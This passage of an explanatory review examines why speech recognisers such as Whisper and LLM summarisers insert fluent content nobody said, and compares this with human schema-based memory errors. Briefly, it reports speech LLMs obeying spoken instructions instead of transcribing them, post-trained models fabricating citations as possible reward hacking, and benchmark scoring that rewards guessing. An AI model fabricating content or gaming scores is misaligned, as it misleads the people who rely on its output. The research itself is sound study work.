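# Why speech and summarisation models insert expected content that was never said

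## Inserted content and the systems that produce it

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text, and summarisation software condenses that text into minutes, reports or medical notes. Both sometimes produce inserted content, meaning words that nothing in the recording supports. These words are usually fluent and suit the occasion, so someone who reads the transcript without playing the audio is unlikely to notice them. Researchers mostly call them hallucinations, though definitions vary.

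In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) sent recorded interviews to Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. In one clip the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April 2023 Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter" and added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." In May it gave the same opening for the same clip, but then added an instruction to dip two or three sticks in an egg wash.

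The opening sentence also contains milder errors: "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut". These are ordinary substitutions, in which a wrong word replaces the one the speaker said. A mishearing is a substitution that the sound explains. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) gives the example of "millimeter" transcribed as "miller made her". Readers can often correct a mishearing (Koenecke and colleagues mention "orchestra violence", where anyone would guess "violins"). They can't correct the recipe this way, because the speaker said no words that correspond to it.

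An omission, the reverse of an insertion, is speech that is missing from the transcript. Some researchers also classify omissions as hallucinations. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), for example, counts long runs of dropped words as hallucination, along with long runs of fabricated ones.

Looping, the repeated output of the same word or phrase, is harder to classify. One speaker in the interviews described Cinderella's arrival at the ball, and Whisper transcribed the sentence almost correctly and then began it again. Frieske and Shi treat looping as a separate error, which they call oscillation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) count it as a hallucination in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. The most useful rule comes from a later dataset by the same group, *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026). Its annotators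 marked a repetition as plain looping if the speaker had said the phrase once, and as a looping hallucination if the phrase was invented.

Whether the peanut-butter clip contains a hallucination may depend on the definition. Frieske and Shi require text that is fluent but semantically unrelated to what the speaker said. The HALAS annotators looked for text with no phonetic correspondence to the audio. The recipe clearly meets the HALAS definition but may well not meet Frieske and Shi's, since the speaker was talking about bread and butter. A definition that requires unrelated text will tend to miss the insertions that fit the context best, which are the ones readers are least likely to catch.

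### How a recogniser makes a transcript

Whisper is the most studied recogniser in this field. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. The software first measures the signal's energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 columns of numbers for 30 seconds of audio. A neural network called the encoder turns these columns into a more abstract description of the sound. A second network, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

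The decoder uses the encoder's description of the audio and the tokens it has already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the simplest setting, it adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the calculation until the most probable token is the one that marks the end. Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Without useful audio, it can only continue the text based on the tokens it has already written.

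Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows. It pads shorter clips with zeros, as *DiCoW* (2025) notes, and processes longer recordings one window at a time. The clips in *Careless Whisper* averaged 10 seconds, so a typical one would leave two thirds of the window empty. In long recordings, the decoder can also receive the previous window's text as context. This helps with ambiguous words, but an error in one window may then cause errors in the next.

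Whisper has a safeguard against writing text over silence. Its decoder assigns a probability, called the no-speech probability, to a special token that means "no speech". Radford and colleagues found this unreliable on its own, so Whisper treats a window as empty only if the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6 and the average log-probability of the written tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). Text that the decoder rates as highly probable can therefore survive even when the no-speech probability is high. Another weakness, which Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, is that the same decoder both writes the text and supplies the evidence for rejecting it. The usual alternative is voice activity detection (VAD), in which a separate program marks the stretches that contain speech.

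Low average probability also triggers a new attempt with more randomness in the choice of tokens, as does very repetitive text on its own. Such a retry may be why the two runs of the peanut-butter clip gave different recipes, although Koenecke and colleagues had left the randomness setting at zero.

Whisper's developers, Radford and colleagues, traced one early kind of insertion to the model's training data. Whisper tended to add speakers' names, which were plausible but almost always wrong. It had learned from 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet, and many of those transcripts name the person speaking, although the audio rarely reveals the name. A short round of extra training on transcripts without speaker names removed the behaviour.

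### Other designs

Whisper and Nvidia's Canary are encoder-decoder models. *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) explains that each token in this design depends on the earlier ones, so the decoder learns an implicit language model from its training transcripts. The design also doesn't tie each token to a particular moment in the audio, so the decoder can keep writing after the speaker has stopped. This is the most common type of decoder among the open models in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a running comparison of recognisers by Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025). In March 2026 they counted 32 decoders of this type, 26 that used CTC, 12 that used large language models and 8 that used transducers.

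Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does without a decoder that writes. For each short frame of audio, a single layer on top of the encoder gives probabilities for the possible letters or word pieces and for a "blank". Software then merges the repeats and deletes the blanks. Given the audio, the output at one frame does not depend on the output at any other (*End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) calls this a strong independence assumption), so there is no half-written sentence to continue. The transducer, which Graves introduced in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), puts some of that dependence back. It adds a network that predicts each token from the previous ones, but it still aligns its output with the audio and can emit nothing at a given step. Neither design rules insertions out. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found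 in Distribution Shift*, found that encoder-only models of the CTC type had the fewest hallucinations relative to their total errors. That is a ratio, however, and these models made many errors. On the HALAS recordings the transducer Parakeet hallucinated in 33.7% of files, slightly above the average of 30.9% for seven models. (Barański and colleagues deliberately chose clips on which recognisers disagreed, so both figures are far too high for everyday use.)

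A speech language model replaces the decoder with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, describe the usual three parts. A speech encoder extracts features, a connector compresses them into a form that the LLM accepts, and the LLM writes the transcript in response to an instruction. Like Whisper's decoder, the LLM writes token by token, but it has already learned from enormous quantities of text and could run as a text-only model. This earlier training on text brings its own errors. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unintended translation and cases in which the model carries out a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it.

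Speech recognisers use decoders with strong expectations about text mainly because these decoders are more accurate. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes two recognisers with the same kind of speech encoder, one with a CTC layer on top and one with a text-writing decoder. On the leaderboard's test of five European languages, the largest decoder version got 4.39% of words wrong and the CTC version 5.84%. Six of the ten most accurate systems for short English recordings were speech language models. The knowledge that helps a decoder resolve a mumbled word correctly also lets it continue a recipe with words nobody said.

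### From transcript to summary

According to the survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025), the most widely used design for speech summarisation is a cascade, in which one program transcribes the recording and a second summarises the transcript without receiving the audio. When the second program is an LLM, it takes in the transcript and an instruction and writes the summary token by token, using the transcript as the first program used audio features. Inserted content can enter at either stage. The LLM may add a detail that the transcript lacks, or it may accurately repeat one that the first program invented. Comparing the summary with the transcript will not reveal the second kind of error.

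Errors can also change in kind as they pass from one system to the next. *SAUCE* (2026) gives the example of a Spanish telephone conversation in which a man called Carlos did not receive assistance. In a summary of the machine-translated conversation, Carlos did not receive attention. With speech recognition errors added, the summary described Carlos himself as showing a lack of interest. Each version reads fluently. More often, the LLM dealt with a damaged transcript by writing in generalities, which loses information but does not falsify it. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) describes a worse possibility in medicine, as an illustration rather than a measured result. A recogniser writes "hypotension" for "hypertension", and the LLM builds a coherent history around the wrong condition.

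Studies disagree on how much speech recognition errors harm an LLM's later output. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two research competitions, found that meeting summaries stayed good across recognisers of differing quality. In *Afrispeech-Dialog* (2025), an LLM grader scored summaries of machine transcripts 2 to 5 points lower on average than summaries of human transcripts. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) tested question answering on synthetic speech and found that recognition errors reduced performance by about the same amount whichever LLM answered, and that a single wrong character could change the question. One likely reason for the disagreement is that people in meetings repeat themselves, so an LLM can often recover a garbled word from the surrounding talk, whereas a question may depend on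 one word. An invented sentence is a different problem because it has no garbled words for the LLM to repair.

### What word error rate misses

The standard measure of a recogniser is word error rate (WER). It compares the transcript with a correct reference and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), then divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

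The peanut-butter clip has six spoken words. The April transcript has two substitutions and nine inserted words, so its WER is 11/6, or 183%. The May transcript has fifteen inserted words and a WER of 283%. A long insertion therefore shows up very clearly in the WER of a single short clip.

In longer recordings and in averages, word error rate can be the same for minor mistakes and invented statements. For example, if a recogniser makes ten small substitutions in a 1,000-word recording, such as "a" for "the", it scores 10/1,000, or 1.0%. Another recogniser that gets every spoken word right but adds an invented ten-word sentence also scores 1.0%. The first transcript is usable as it is, but the second attributes a statement to someone who never made it.

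This is more than a theoretical worry. Frieske and Shi spoiled the training data of a recogniser by mixing in recordings with the wrong text attached. One of the resulting models scored 6.99% on clean test speech, slightly better than the 7.27% of the unspoiled model. In HALAS, hallucinations turned up in utterances with a WER as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one word in sixteen. WER is just as blind to the meaning of substitutions. Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, give the example of a patient who reports "some extra bleeding" and a transcript in which "is" has become "isn't". They asked two clinicians to rate how far the errors in 298 patient utterances changed the clinical picture, and WER correlated poorly with the ratings. (The clinicians initially agreed with each other on 79% of cases, so their judgement is not a perfect yardstick either.)

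WER is undefined for non-speech audio, such as silence, noise or music, because N, the number of words in the reference, is zero. Researchers therefore report a hallucination rate, the share of units that contain inserted content, but the units vary between studies. Koenecke and colleagues counted audio segments, while Yan and colleagues divided hallucinated tokens by the tokens in the reference, so their percentages are not comparable.

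### Expectations, and a dispute over names

Psychologists have long studied how people fill gaps with what they expect. Their central term is the schema, which means organised general knowledge of what a kind of thing, place or event usually contains. Someone with a schema for kitchens may remember a sink in a kitchen where they never saw one.

The corresponding term for a model is the prior, which is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text before it takes account of the recording or source. After "Take the bread and add butter", another cooking instruction has a high prior whatever the microphone picked up.

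Researchers disagree about whether to call the resulting errors "hallucinations". In people, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, and a confabulation is a false memory report made without intent to deceive. Barański and colleagues (2025) attribute the popularity of "hallucination" to the habit of treating software as human. They think "confabulation" is the better analogy for most falsehoods from language models. They keep "hallucination" for systems that process an input signal, such as speech recognisers, because they consider the errors there to be false perceptions. Atwany and colleagues draw the same parallel with perception.

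That reasoning fits the material Barański and colleagues worked with, in which Whisper returned words for sounds that contained no speech. It fits the peanut-butter clip less well, because Whisper transcribed most of the speech correctly and then continued on the same subject, which looks more like filling a gap than perceiving something absent. "Confabulation" is the closer fit for summarisers that work from text, since they have no sound to misperceive. "Hallucination" also implies that the cause lies in processing the sound, while "confabulation" implies that it lies in writing the text. "Inserted content" leaves the cause to be determined by experiment.

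## Theory: why weak evidence lets learned expectations write the text

Suppose a patient tells a doctor either "no known allergies" or "known allergies", and a cough covers the start of the phrase. To choose between the two transcripts, a recogniser can use the sound itself and how often people say each phrase. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines them:

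P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability of a transcript given the recording. On the right, P(sound | words) is the acoustic evidence, meaning how probable this sound would be if the speaker had said those words, and P(words) is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, one multiplies the two terms for every candidate transcript and scales the results to add up to 100%.

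Suppose the prior is 95% for "no known allergies" and 5% for "known allergies". The result depends on how much better "known allergies" matches the sound.

| How many times more probable the sound is under "known allergies" | Calculation | Probability of "known allergies" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 / (500 + 95) | 84% |
| 19 | 95 / (95 + 95) | 50% |
| 2 | 10 / (10 + 95) | 9.5% |
| 1 (uninformative sound) | 5 / (5 + 95) | 5% |

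A recogniser that always writes the most probable transcript will write "no known allergies" at every ratio below 19 to 1. At 2 to 1, it still writes "no known allergies" even though the sound slightly supports "known allergies". The transcript is identical to that of a clear denial because the text does not show the 9.5% probability that the speaker said "known allergies".

None of this is a malfunction. If the 95% matches the clinic's patients, then "no known allergies" is right 19 times out of 20 when the sound is uninformative, and no other guess does better. The trouble is that every one of the errors concerns a patient with an allergy. Expectations also do a lot of useful work in ordinary speech: Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, found that 33% to 49% of correctly transcribed single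 words, depending on the recogniser, relied only weakly on their own stretch of sound. (Psychologists have applied the same rule to human memory.)

Silence is harder for the theory to explain. Clean silence is far more probable if nobody spoke than if somebody gave a cooking instruction, so an ideal user of Bayes' rule would leave the transcript blank under almost any prior. A recogniser that writes over silence must therefore have learned P(sound | words) badly, perhaps because its training included too few empty transcripts. So evidence may be weak because the sound carries little information or because the model makes little use of the information it has.

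### The prior inside an end-to-end model

Older recognisers computed the two factors separately. They added the logarithm of an acoustic score to the logarithm of a language-model score and looked for the words with the highest total (*Internal Language Model Estimation based Adaptive Language Model Fusion for Domain Adaptation*, 2022). Engineers could inspect or replace the language model on its own. An end-to-end model such as Whisper computes P(words | sound) directly and has no separate language model.

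An end-to-end model still has expectations about text. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, point out that Bayes' rule applies to such a model too, except that the same learned parameters determine both the likelihood and the prior. They call the prior the internal language model. Calculating it exactly would mean averaging over every possible recording, so they approximate it by setting the encoder's contribution to zero and letting the rest of the network predict each token from the previous tokens alone.

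Meng and colleagues did this with two recognisers trained on 30,000 hours of speech from Microsoft services. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so a lower figure means better prediction. With a vocabulary of about 4,000 tokens, a model with no learned expectations would score about 4,000. The transducer scored 99.4 and the encoder-decoder 796.7, while a separate language model trained on the same transcripts scored 30.1.

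Both recognisers had clearly learned something about which words follow which, but the encoder-decoder's score is surprisingly poor for a design whose decoder receives all its own earlier output. Meng and colleagues conclude that this decoder needs the encoder's input to do its language modelling. The estimate also depends on replacing the encoder's output with zeros, which, according to *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022), is reasonable for familiar kinds of speech but can give unreliable results on unfamiliar ones. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) silence the recording instead of the encoder and measure the probability that the model assigns to a chosen phrase. This is closer to what happens when a recogniser processes a real gap in speech.

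Subtracting the internal prior gives better evidence that it affects transcripts. Meng and colleagues took two recognisers that had not been trained on audiobooks and added an outside language model suited to that material. When they also subtracted the internal language model's scores, the encoder-decoder's word error rate on one audiobook test fell from 5.33% to 4.87%, and the transducer's fell from 7.53% to 6.36%. Subtraction helped less on dictation and meetings, which resembled the training data, as one would expect if the recognisers had been applying expectations from office speech to novels.

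CTC models should have weaker learned expectations because, as *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR* (2021) notes, their independence assumption keeps them from modelling how one token depends on another. In practice they still learn some of this dependence, because the encoder processes the whole clip before the output layer predicts any tokens. *Mask The Bias* (2023) argues that CTC models therefore learn an internal language model, and estimates it by masking parts of the audio.

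Yang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Context-Dependent Internal Language Model Estimation for CTC*, tested the idea by training a small language model to imitate a CTC recogniser's output. They then transcribed TED talks, which were unfamiliar to the recogniser, with the help of an outside language model. The word error rate was 15.9% when they did not subtract an estimate of the recogniser's internal language model. It fell to 14.9% when they subtracted an estimate based on single-token frequencies, and to 13.8% with their best estimate, which also used the preceding tokens. So the CTC model had learned something about word sequences. Yang and colleagues assume, plausibly, that this knowledge is relatively weak.

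### How one inserted token leads to the next

An encoder-decoder or speech language model applies its expectations afresh at every token. For a single step, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(next token | earlier tokens, sound) ∝ P(sound | earlier tokens, next token) × P(next token | earlier tokens)

If the sound fits every candidate equally well, the first factor on the right is the same for all of them and cancels out. The next token then depends only on the text so far, including any text the model has invented.

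The peanut-butter clip shows how this could produce a recipe. The speaker has stopped, and Whisper has written "Take the bread and add butter." The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

1. The decoder gives 50% to "In" and 45% to the token that ends the transcript. It writes "In".
2. Transcripts almost never stop after the word "In", so the ending token drops to 1%. A word like "a" becomes the favourite.
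3. "In a large" makes a container likely, and "mixing bowl" makes a verb like "combine" likely. The ending token stays near 1% until the sentence is complete.
4. At the full stop the ending token is a serious candidate again. But the text now contains two cooking instructions where it had one, so a third is more probable than the second was.

Only the first choice was close. The sentence "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" has nine words. If the decoder had a 1% chance of stopping before each of the eight words after the first, it would finish the sentence 92% of the time when sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and every time when always taking the most likely token. Insertions should therefore be whole phrases or sentences more often than single words.

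Training can make this worse, because a decoder usually learns to predict each token from the correct earlier tokens but in use has only its own output, mistakes included. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) list it among the causes that earlier studies proposed, along with snowballing, in which a model builds on its own previous error. They give little importance to word-by-word writing, since people also produce one word at a time. They attribute errors to fitting a model to the overall distribution of language, whatever the order of writing. That could account for the first wrong word, but the model's reliance on its own output is still needed to explain why eight more follow it.

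### Summaries and note templates

For a summariser, the transcript takes the place of the sound:

P(summary | transcript) ∝ P(transcript | summary) × P(summary)

The transcript is usually strong evidence about topics that people discussed at length. It provides little evidence about topics they mentioned in passing, and often none about topics they left out. The prior comes from pretraining, the LLM's initial training on text, where it learns what minutes, letters and medical notes normally contain.

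A note template triggers that prior at a particular place. When the text so far ends with the heading "Allergies:", the most common continuation in finished notes is probably some version of "no known allergies". If nobody mentioned allergies, the correct entry would be "not discussed", but nothing in the transcript rules out the usual one. The completed note then implies that the doctor asked about allergies and the patient answered. An LLM writing a free-form paragraph could have skipped the subject.

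The nearest experimental parallel concerns citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested twelve versions of open language models on 900 questions in law, science and medicine, a third of which had no correct citation. Some of the models were raw text predictors, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the raw ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. It also had a larger effect than asking for an equally long answer, by 28.4 points in a corrected analysis and 12.6 in the preregistered one.

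Naboulsi notes that plain instruction-following could explain the result. Even if it does, note templates could still cause the same problem, since a heading works much like an instruction to write something. The parallel is loose, however, because the models had to recall references from memory, while a summariser has a transcript and could in principle find that a heading's topic is missing.

### Other causes

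Faulty training data might explain why a model fails to recognise silence, which the Bayesian account does not. If a subtitle file displays a translator's credit or a thank-you while nobody is speaking, a recogniser trained on it will associate silence with that text. In the formula, this raises P(sound | words) for the phrase, so silence becomes positive evidence for it. Whisper's tendency to add speakers' names came from its training transcripts in a similar way. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala mention subtitle-style endings among Whisper's known outputs for non-speech audio, which is consistent with this explanation. But a phrase that ends thousands of videos would also have a high prior, so either explanation could account for its appearance over silence. A better test would be whether the model outputs the phrase more often for silence than for equally uninformative noise.

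Decoding settings determine how probabilities turn into text. A decoder that always takes the most probable token will output it even when its lead is narrow, as with "In" above. Random sampling sometimes selects an improbable token, which then influences the tokens that follow. A stricter threshold for rejecting a window as empty lets less invented text through but discards more real speech. These settings can change how often insertions reach the transcript, but the inserted content still comes from what the model has learned.

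A third possible cause is scoring that favours a guess over a blank. Kalai and colleagues make a two-part argument for this in language models generally. The first part is about pretraining and applies even if the training text has no errors. They prove that a model's rate of false outputs is at least about twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid statements with false ones. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. This applies to transcripts only by analogy, because the recording should contain what was said, so a recogniser doesn't have to recall it.

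The second part explains why further training doesn't remove the errors. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

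A 2026 version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds an experiment with 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from late 2025. The fix it tested was to have each model answer twice and withhold its answer if the two attempts disagreed. This cut errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. With a one-point penalty for each error, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who chose models by accuracy alone would therefore reject the fix even though it reduced errors. The experiment shows how scoring could cause guessing to persist, but it doesn't establish that scoring produced the guessing in these models.

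Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the argument about incentives. They hold that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, must always continue the text and cannot withhold output on its own, so any "I don't know" is just another learned phrase. They argue that only an outside check can eliminate false statements, and cite their own system, which compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those that fail. Such a check can be expected to work where the database covers the subject, but its success doesn't prove that training can't help. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

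Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim fits speech recognition poorly, because speech recognition models can output no text. Whisper has a token for "no speech" and a token that ends the transcript, and a CTC model can output only blanks. A theory therefore needs to explain why these models do so too rarely.

Word error rate encourages guessing in mumbled speech but discourages it in silence. Suppose a recogniser is unsure about a short stretch of sound. Let q be the probability that the sound contains a spoken word, and p the probability that the recogniser's best guess is the right word. Leaving a blank adds q errors on average, because the blank is wrong only if there was a word. Guessing adds 1 − p, because any wrong guess counts as one substitution or one insertion. Guessing therefore produces fewer errors on average when p is greater than 1 − q. If somebody certainly spoke, q is 1 and any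 guess with a chance of being right is better than leaving a blank. If q is 0.5, guessing can never do better, since p cannot exceed q. In practice the penalty for writing over silence may rarely apply, because word error rate is undefined for clips without speech.

Public test sets can also reward errors directly. Lebryk and colleagues examined eleven open recognisers on VoxPopuli, a test set of European Parliament speeches. Its reference transcripts contain many mistakes. The six recognisers with the lowest word error rates (5.4% to 5.8%) reproduced 18% to 30% of the mistakes that the audio contradicts, while those with error rates of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%. Most of these mistakes were wrong or missing words, and only 86 of 1,113 were insertions.

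In another test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced spoken numbers in recordings from LibriSpeech, a test set of audiobooks, and the top recognisers still wrote the exact number about 40% of the time. For several of the models most prone to copying VoxPopuli's mistakes, the recording made the hidden number easier to predict when the voice came from the test set, but hardly did so when a generic voice read the same sentence. Expectations about text alone can't explain that difference. These models had apparently learned to use the voice or the recording conditions as a clue to the expected transcript, though Lebryk and colleagues don't know how this arises in training. The result complicates the division between sound and prior, because sound from elsewhere in a clip can strengthen an expectation about a word that isn't audible.

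### Four predictions

If learned expectations fill the gaps that weak evidence leaves, four things should follow.

1. Insertions should become more frequent as the evidence thins. Recognisers should insert more in noise and long pauses than in clear speech, and summarisers more on topics that the speakers barely touched. Stray subtitles would produce a different pattern, with peaks at the particular sounds that accompanied them in training, such as silence or closing music.

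2. Inserted content should be typical of the training data or of the setting. With no context, that means stock phrases. After a few words about bread and butter, it means a recipe. Stray subtitles could account for the stock phrases but hardly for the recipe.

3. Insertions should increase with the weight a model gives to text context. Larger language models and decoders that read their own earlier output should be more prone to them, and CTC models less. Yan and colleagues report an early sign of this. As they enlarged the language model in their recogniser from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, word error rate on clear speech fell from 6.58% to 4.69%, while their hallucination rate rose from 8.69% to 12.76%. Only the direction is usable, because by their own definition the rate for the smallest model could not exceed its insertion rate of 0.74%.

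4. Insertions should be fluent enough to pass simple checks. The decoder writes what it rates as probable, so spelling and grammar will usually be correct, and a filter based on the decoder's own confidence will often let the text through. Looping is the obvious exception, since a program can detect repetition without hearing the audio. If most other insertions turned out to be garbled or out of place, the account would be in trouble.

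## Experiments on people: schemas in memory and in hearing

Psychologists began testing similar ideas on people almost a century ago. In their experiments, the evidence is a fading memory or an unclear sound, and the prior comes from a schema, such as what a person knows about offices or visits to the doctor. The experimenter chooses what participants read, see or hear, so can tell which parts of their reports are additions.

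### Stories and routines

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story, and write it down from memory about 15 minutes later, then again after days, months or years. The story puzzled his readers. Near the end, for example, something black comes out of a man's mouth and he dies, with no explanation. In *Remembering* (1932), Bartlett described how the retellings became shorter and more conventional. People changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing, and supplied reasons for events the story had left unexplained. In lecture slides on the experiment, Van Selst (2013) sorts the changes into lost detail, detail made more familiar, and new detail. Only the new detail corresponds to inserted content, since replacing a canoe with a boat is closer to substitution.

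Bartlett's method was loose. Roediger and McDermott (1995) note in *Creating False Memories* that he printed sample retellings but no totals, so nobody can work out how common the additions were. His instructions also put little stress on accuracy. Gauld and Stephenson (1967) found that people made far fewer errors when the instructions demanded accuracy, which suggests that some of Bartlett's readers were simply telling a good story. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, found that whether repeated recall gets better or worse depends largely on the interval between tests, and that it tends to improve when the intervals are short.

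According to Roediger and McDermott, by 1995 nobody had replicated Bartlett's result for people who retold the story repeatedly. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, then followed Bartlett's procedure closely. They tested people after 15 minutes, a week and, where they could still reach them, six months. People forgot much of the story, and the proportion of distorted material grew with the delay. At long delays they also added statements of their own. People therefore show the pattern in the first prediction, that additions become more frequent as the evidence gets weaker.

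Ost and Costall (2002), in *Misremembering Bartlett*, point out that Bartlett also described several impressively detailed and accurate retellings, and that his data don't show that memory is inherently unreliable.

Bartlett also passed stories along a chain, in which each person read and retold the previous person's version. *Bartlett revisited* used word lists to compare this method directly with repeated recall by one person. Recall of the original words held steady when the same person repeated it but fell markedly along a chain. Someone who recalls a list again can still draw on a memory of the original, while the next person in a chain has only the latest version. A summariser that receives a transcript without the audio is in the same position as the next person in the chain.

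In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) used much more ordinary stories to study scripts, which are schemas for routine activities such as eating in a restaurant. They first checked that people share these scripts. Thirty-three students each listed about 20 things that people do in a restaurant, and of the 730 actions they mentioned in total, only four were listed by just one student.

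In a later experiment, 18 other students read 18 short stories based on such scripts. In one, John feels ill and goes to the doctor. He checks in with the receptionist and looks through some magazines, a nurse asks him to undress, and the doctor prescribes pills. The story never mentions an examination. After 20 minutes on another task, the students had one minute per story to write down what they remembered. Bower and colleagues asked them to be accurate and to reproduce the text word for word, or give the gist where they couldn't.

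When the students had read only one story based on a given script, they recalled on average 3.03 actions stated in the story and 0.80 that belonged to the script but not to the story. They also recalled 0.39 other actions, many of which were summaries, such as "She heated some water" for a series of steps in making coffee. Additions from the script made up 19% of what they recalled and were about twice as common as all other additions combined, as the second prediction requires. The students still remembered the text well. They recalled 38% of the stated actions but only about 7% of the unstated script actions, based on Bower and colleagues' rough count of 12 per story.

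Reading a second story based on the same script, such as Bill's visit to the dentist, raised the proportion of additions to 31%. A third story did not raise it further (28%). In a recognition test, 45 students rated sentences from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had). After one story per script, stated actions averaged 5.46, unstated script actions 3.91 and false but plausible statements 1.71. After two stories the rating for unstated actions rose to 4.62, while the other two hardly moved. Some of this is a simple mix-up of John's visit with Bill's. But ratings also rose for script actions that appeared in none of the stories, which suggests that the second story had strengthened the general expectation. (Bower and colleagues warn that they had not designed the experiment for that comparison.)

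It's debatable whether all of these additions are memory errors. Writers leave out steps that everyone knows, so a reader who writes that the doctor examined John has understood the story correctly. Readers were also allowed to give the gist, which may have encouraged additions. The standard for a transcript is stricter, because a sentence that nobody spoke is inserted content even if it is true.

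### An office without books

Brewer and Treyens (1981) avoided this problem by using a room in which the obvious inference was wrong. Participants waited for about 35 seconds in what seemed to be a graduate student's office. The experimenter then took them to another room and asked what they had seen. Of the 30 who wrote down their recollections without further help, 29 remembered the desk and the chair next to it, and eight remembered a skull. Nine remembered books, although the office had none.

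Those nine people are the study's best-known result, and textbooks sometimes overstate it. In Macmillan's textbook illustration *False Memories of a Psychology Professor's Office*, "many participants" falsely remember books, a telephone, a lamp and several other things. In the original data, nine of the 30 participants added books, the object that offices are most likely to contain. Very few added the others, with one person remembering a telephone and one a lamp.

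Some of the nine may have made their mistake while they were still in the room. Steyvers and Hemmer (2012), in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*, asked people to name the objects in a photograph of the same office while looking at it, and three named a book. Other objects in the picture look rather like books. These three people were not relying on memory, and expectation had probably affected how they interpreted an ambiguous shape.

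Steyvers and Hemmer also object more broadly that experiments of this kind remove what people most expect, so relying on expectation is bound to lead to errors, whereas in most offices someone who "remembers" books will be right. Steyvers and Hemmer showed people unaltered photographs of kitchens, offices, dining rooms, hotel rooms and streets for either 2 or 10 seconds and asked them to recall the objects. Recollections of objects typical of the scene were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 18% for untypical objects.

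Both sets of results can be true because they concern different situations. Photographs of ordinary rooms are like ordinary speech, where the expected word is usually right. A pause in a recording is more like the office without books, because any words a recogniser writes there will be wrong, however typical they are.

People are also good at remembering things that violate a schema. Bower and colleagues inserted small mishaps into their stories, such as a menu in French that the customer can't read. Twenty-four students later recalled 53% of these interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of irrelevant details, such as the print on the menu. Surprises probably attract attention and leave a stronger memory, with fewer gaps for expectation to fill. But being unusual isn't enough. The irrelevant details weren't part of the script either, but unlike the interruptions, they didn't affect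 what happened next.

Lew and Howe (2016) showed people rooms with familiar objects in odd places, such as a pan on a stool in a kitchen. People were more likely to recall an object if they had seen it in an unexpected place. But when they put these objects back into the scene, they tended to put them where such things usually belong, such as the stove for the pan. So people can remember the surprising part of an event correctly and still fill in a conventional detail around it.

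### The missing word

The largest effects come from lists of words. Roediger and McDermott revived a method that James Deese had published in 1959 and other researchers had largely ignored. They read out lists of words that are all associated with a missing word, such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream" for "sleep".

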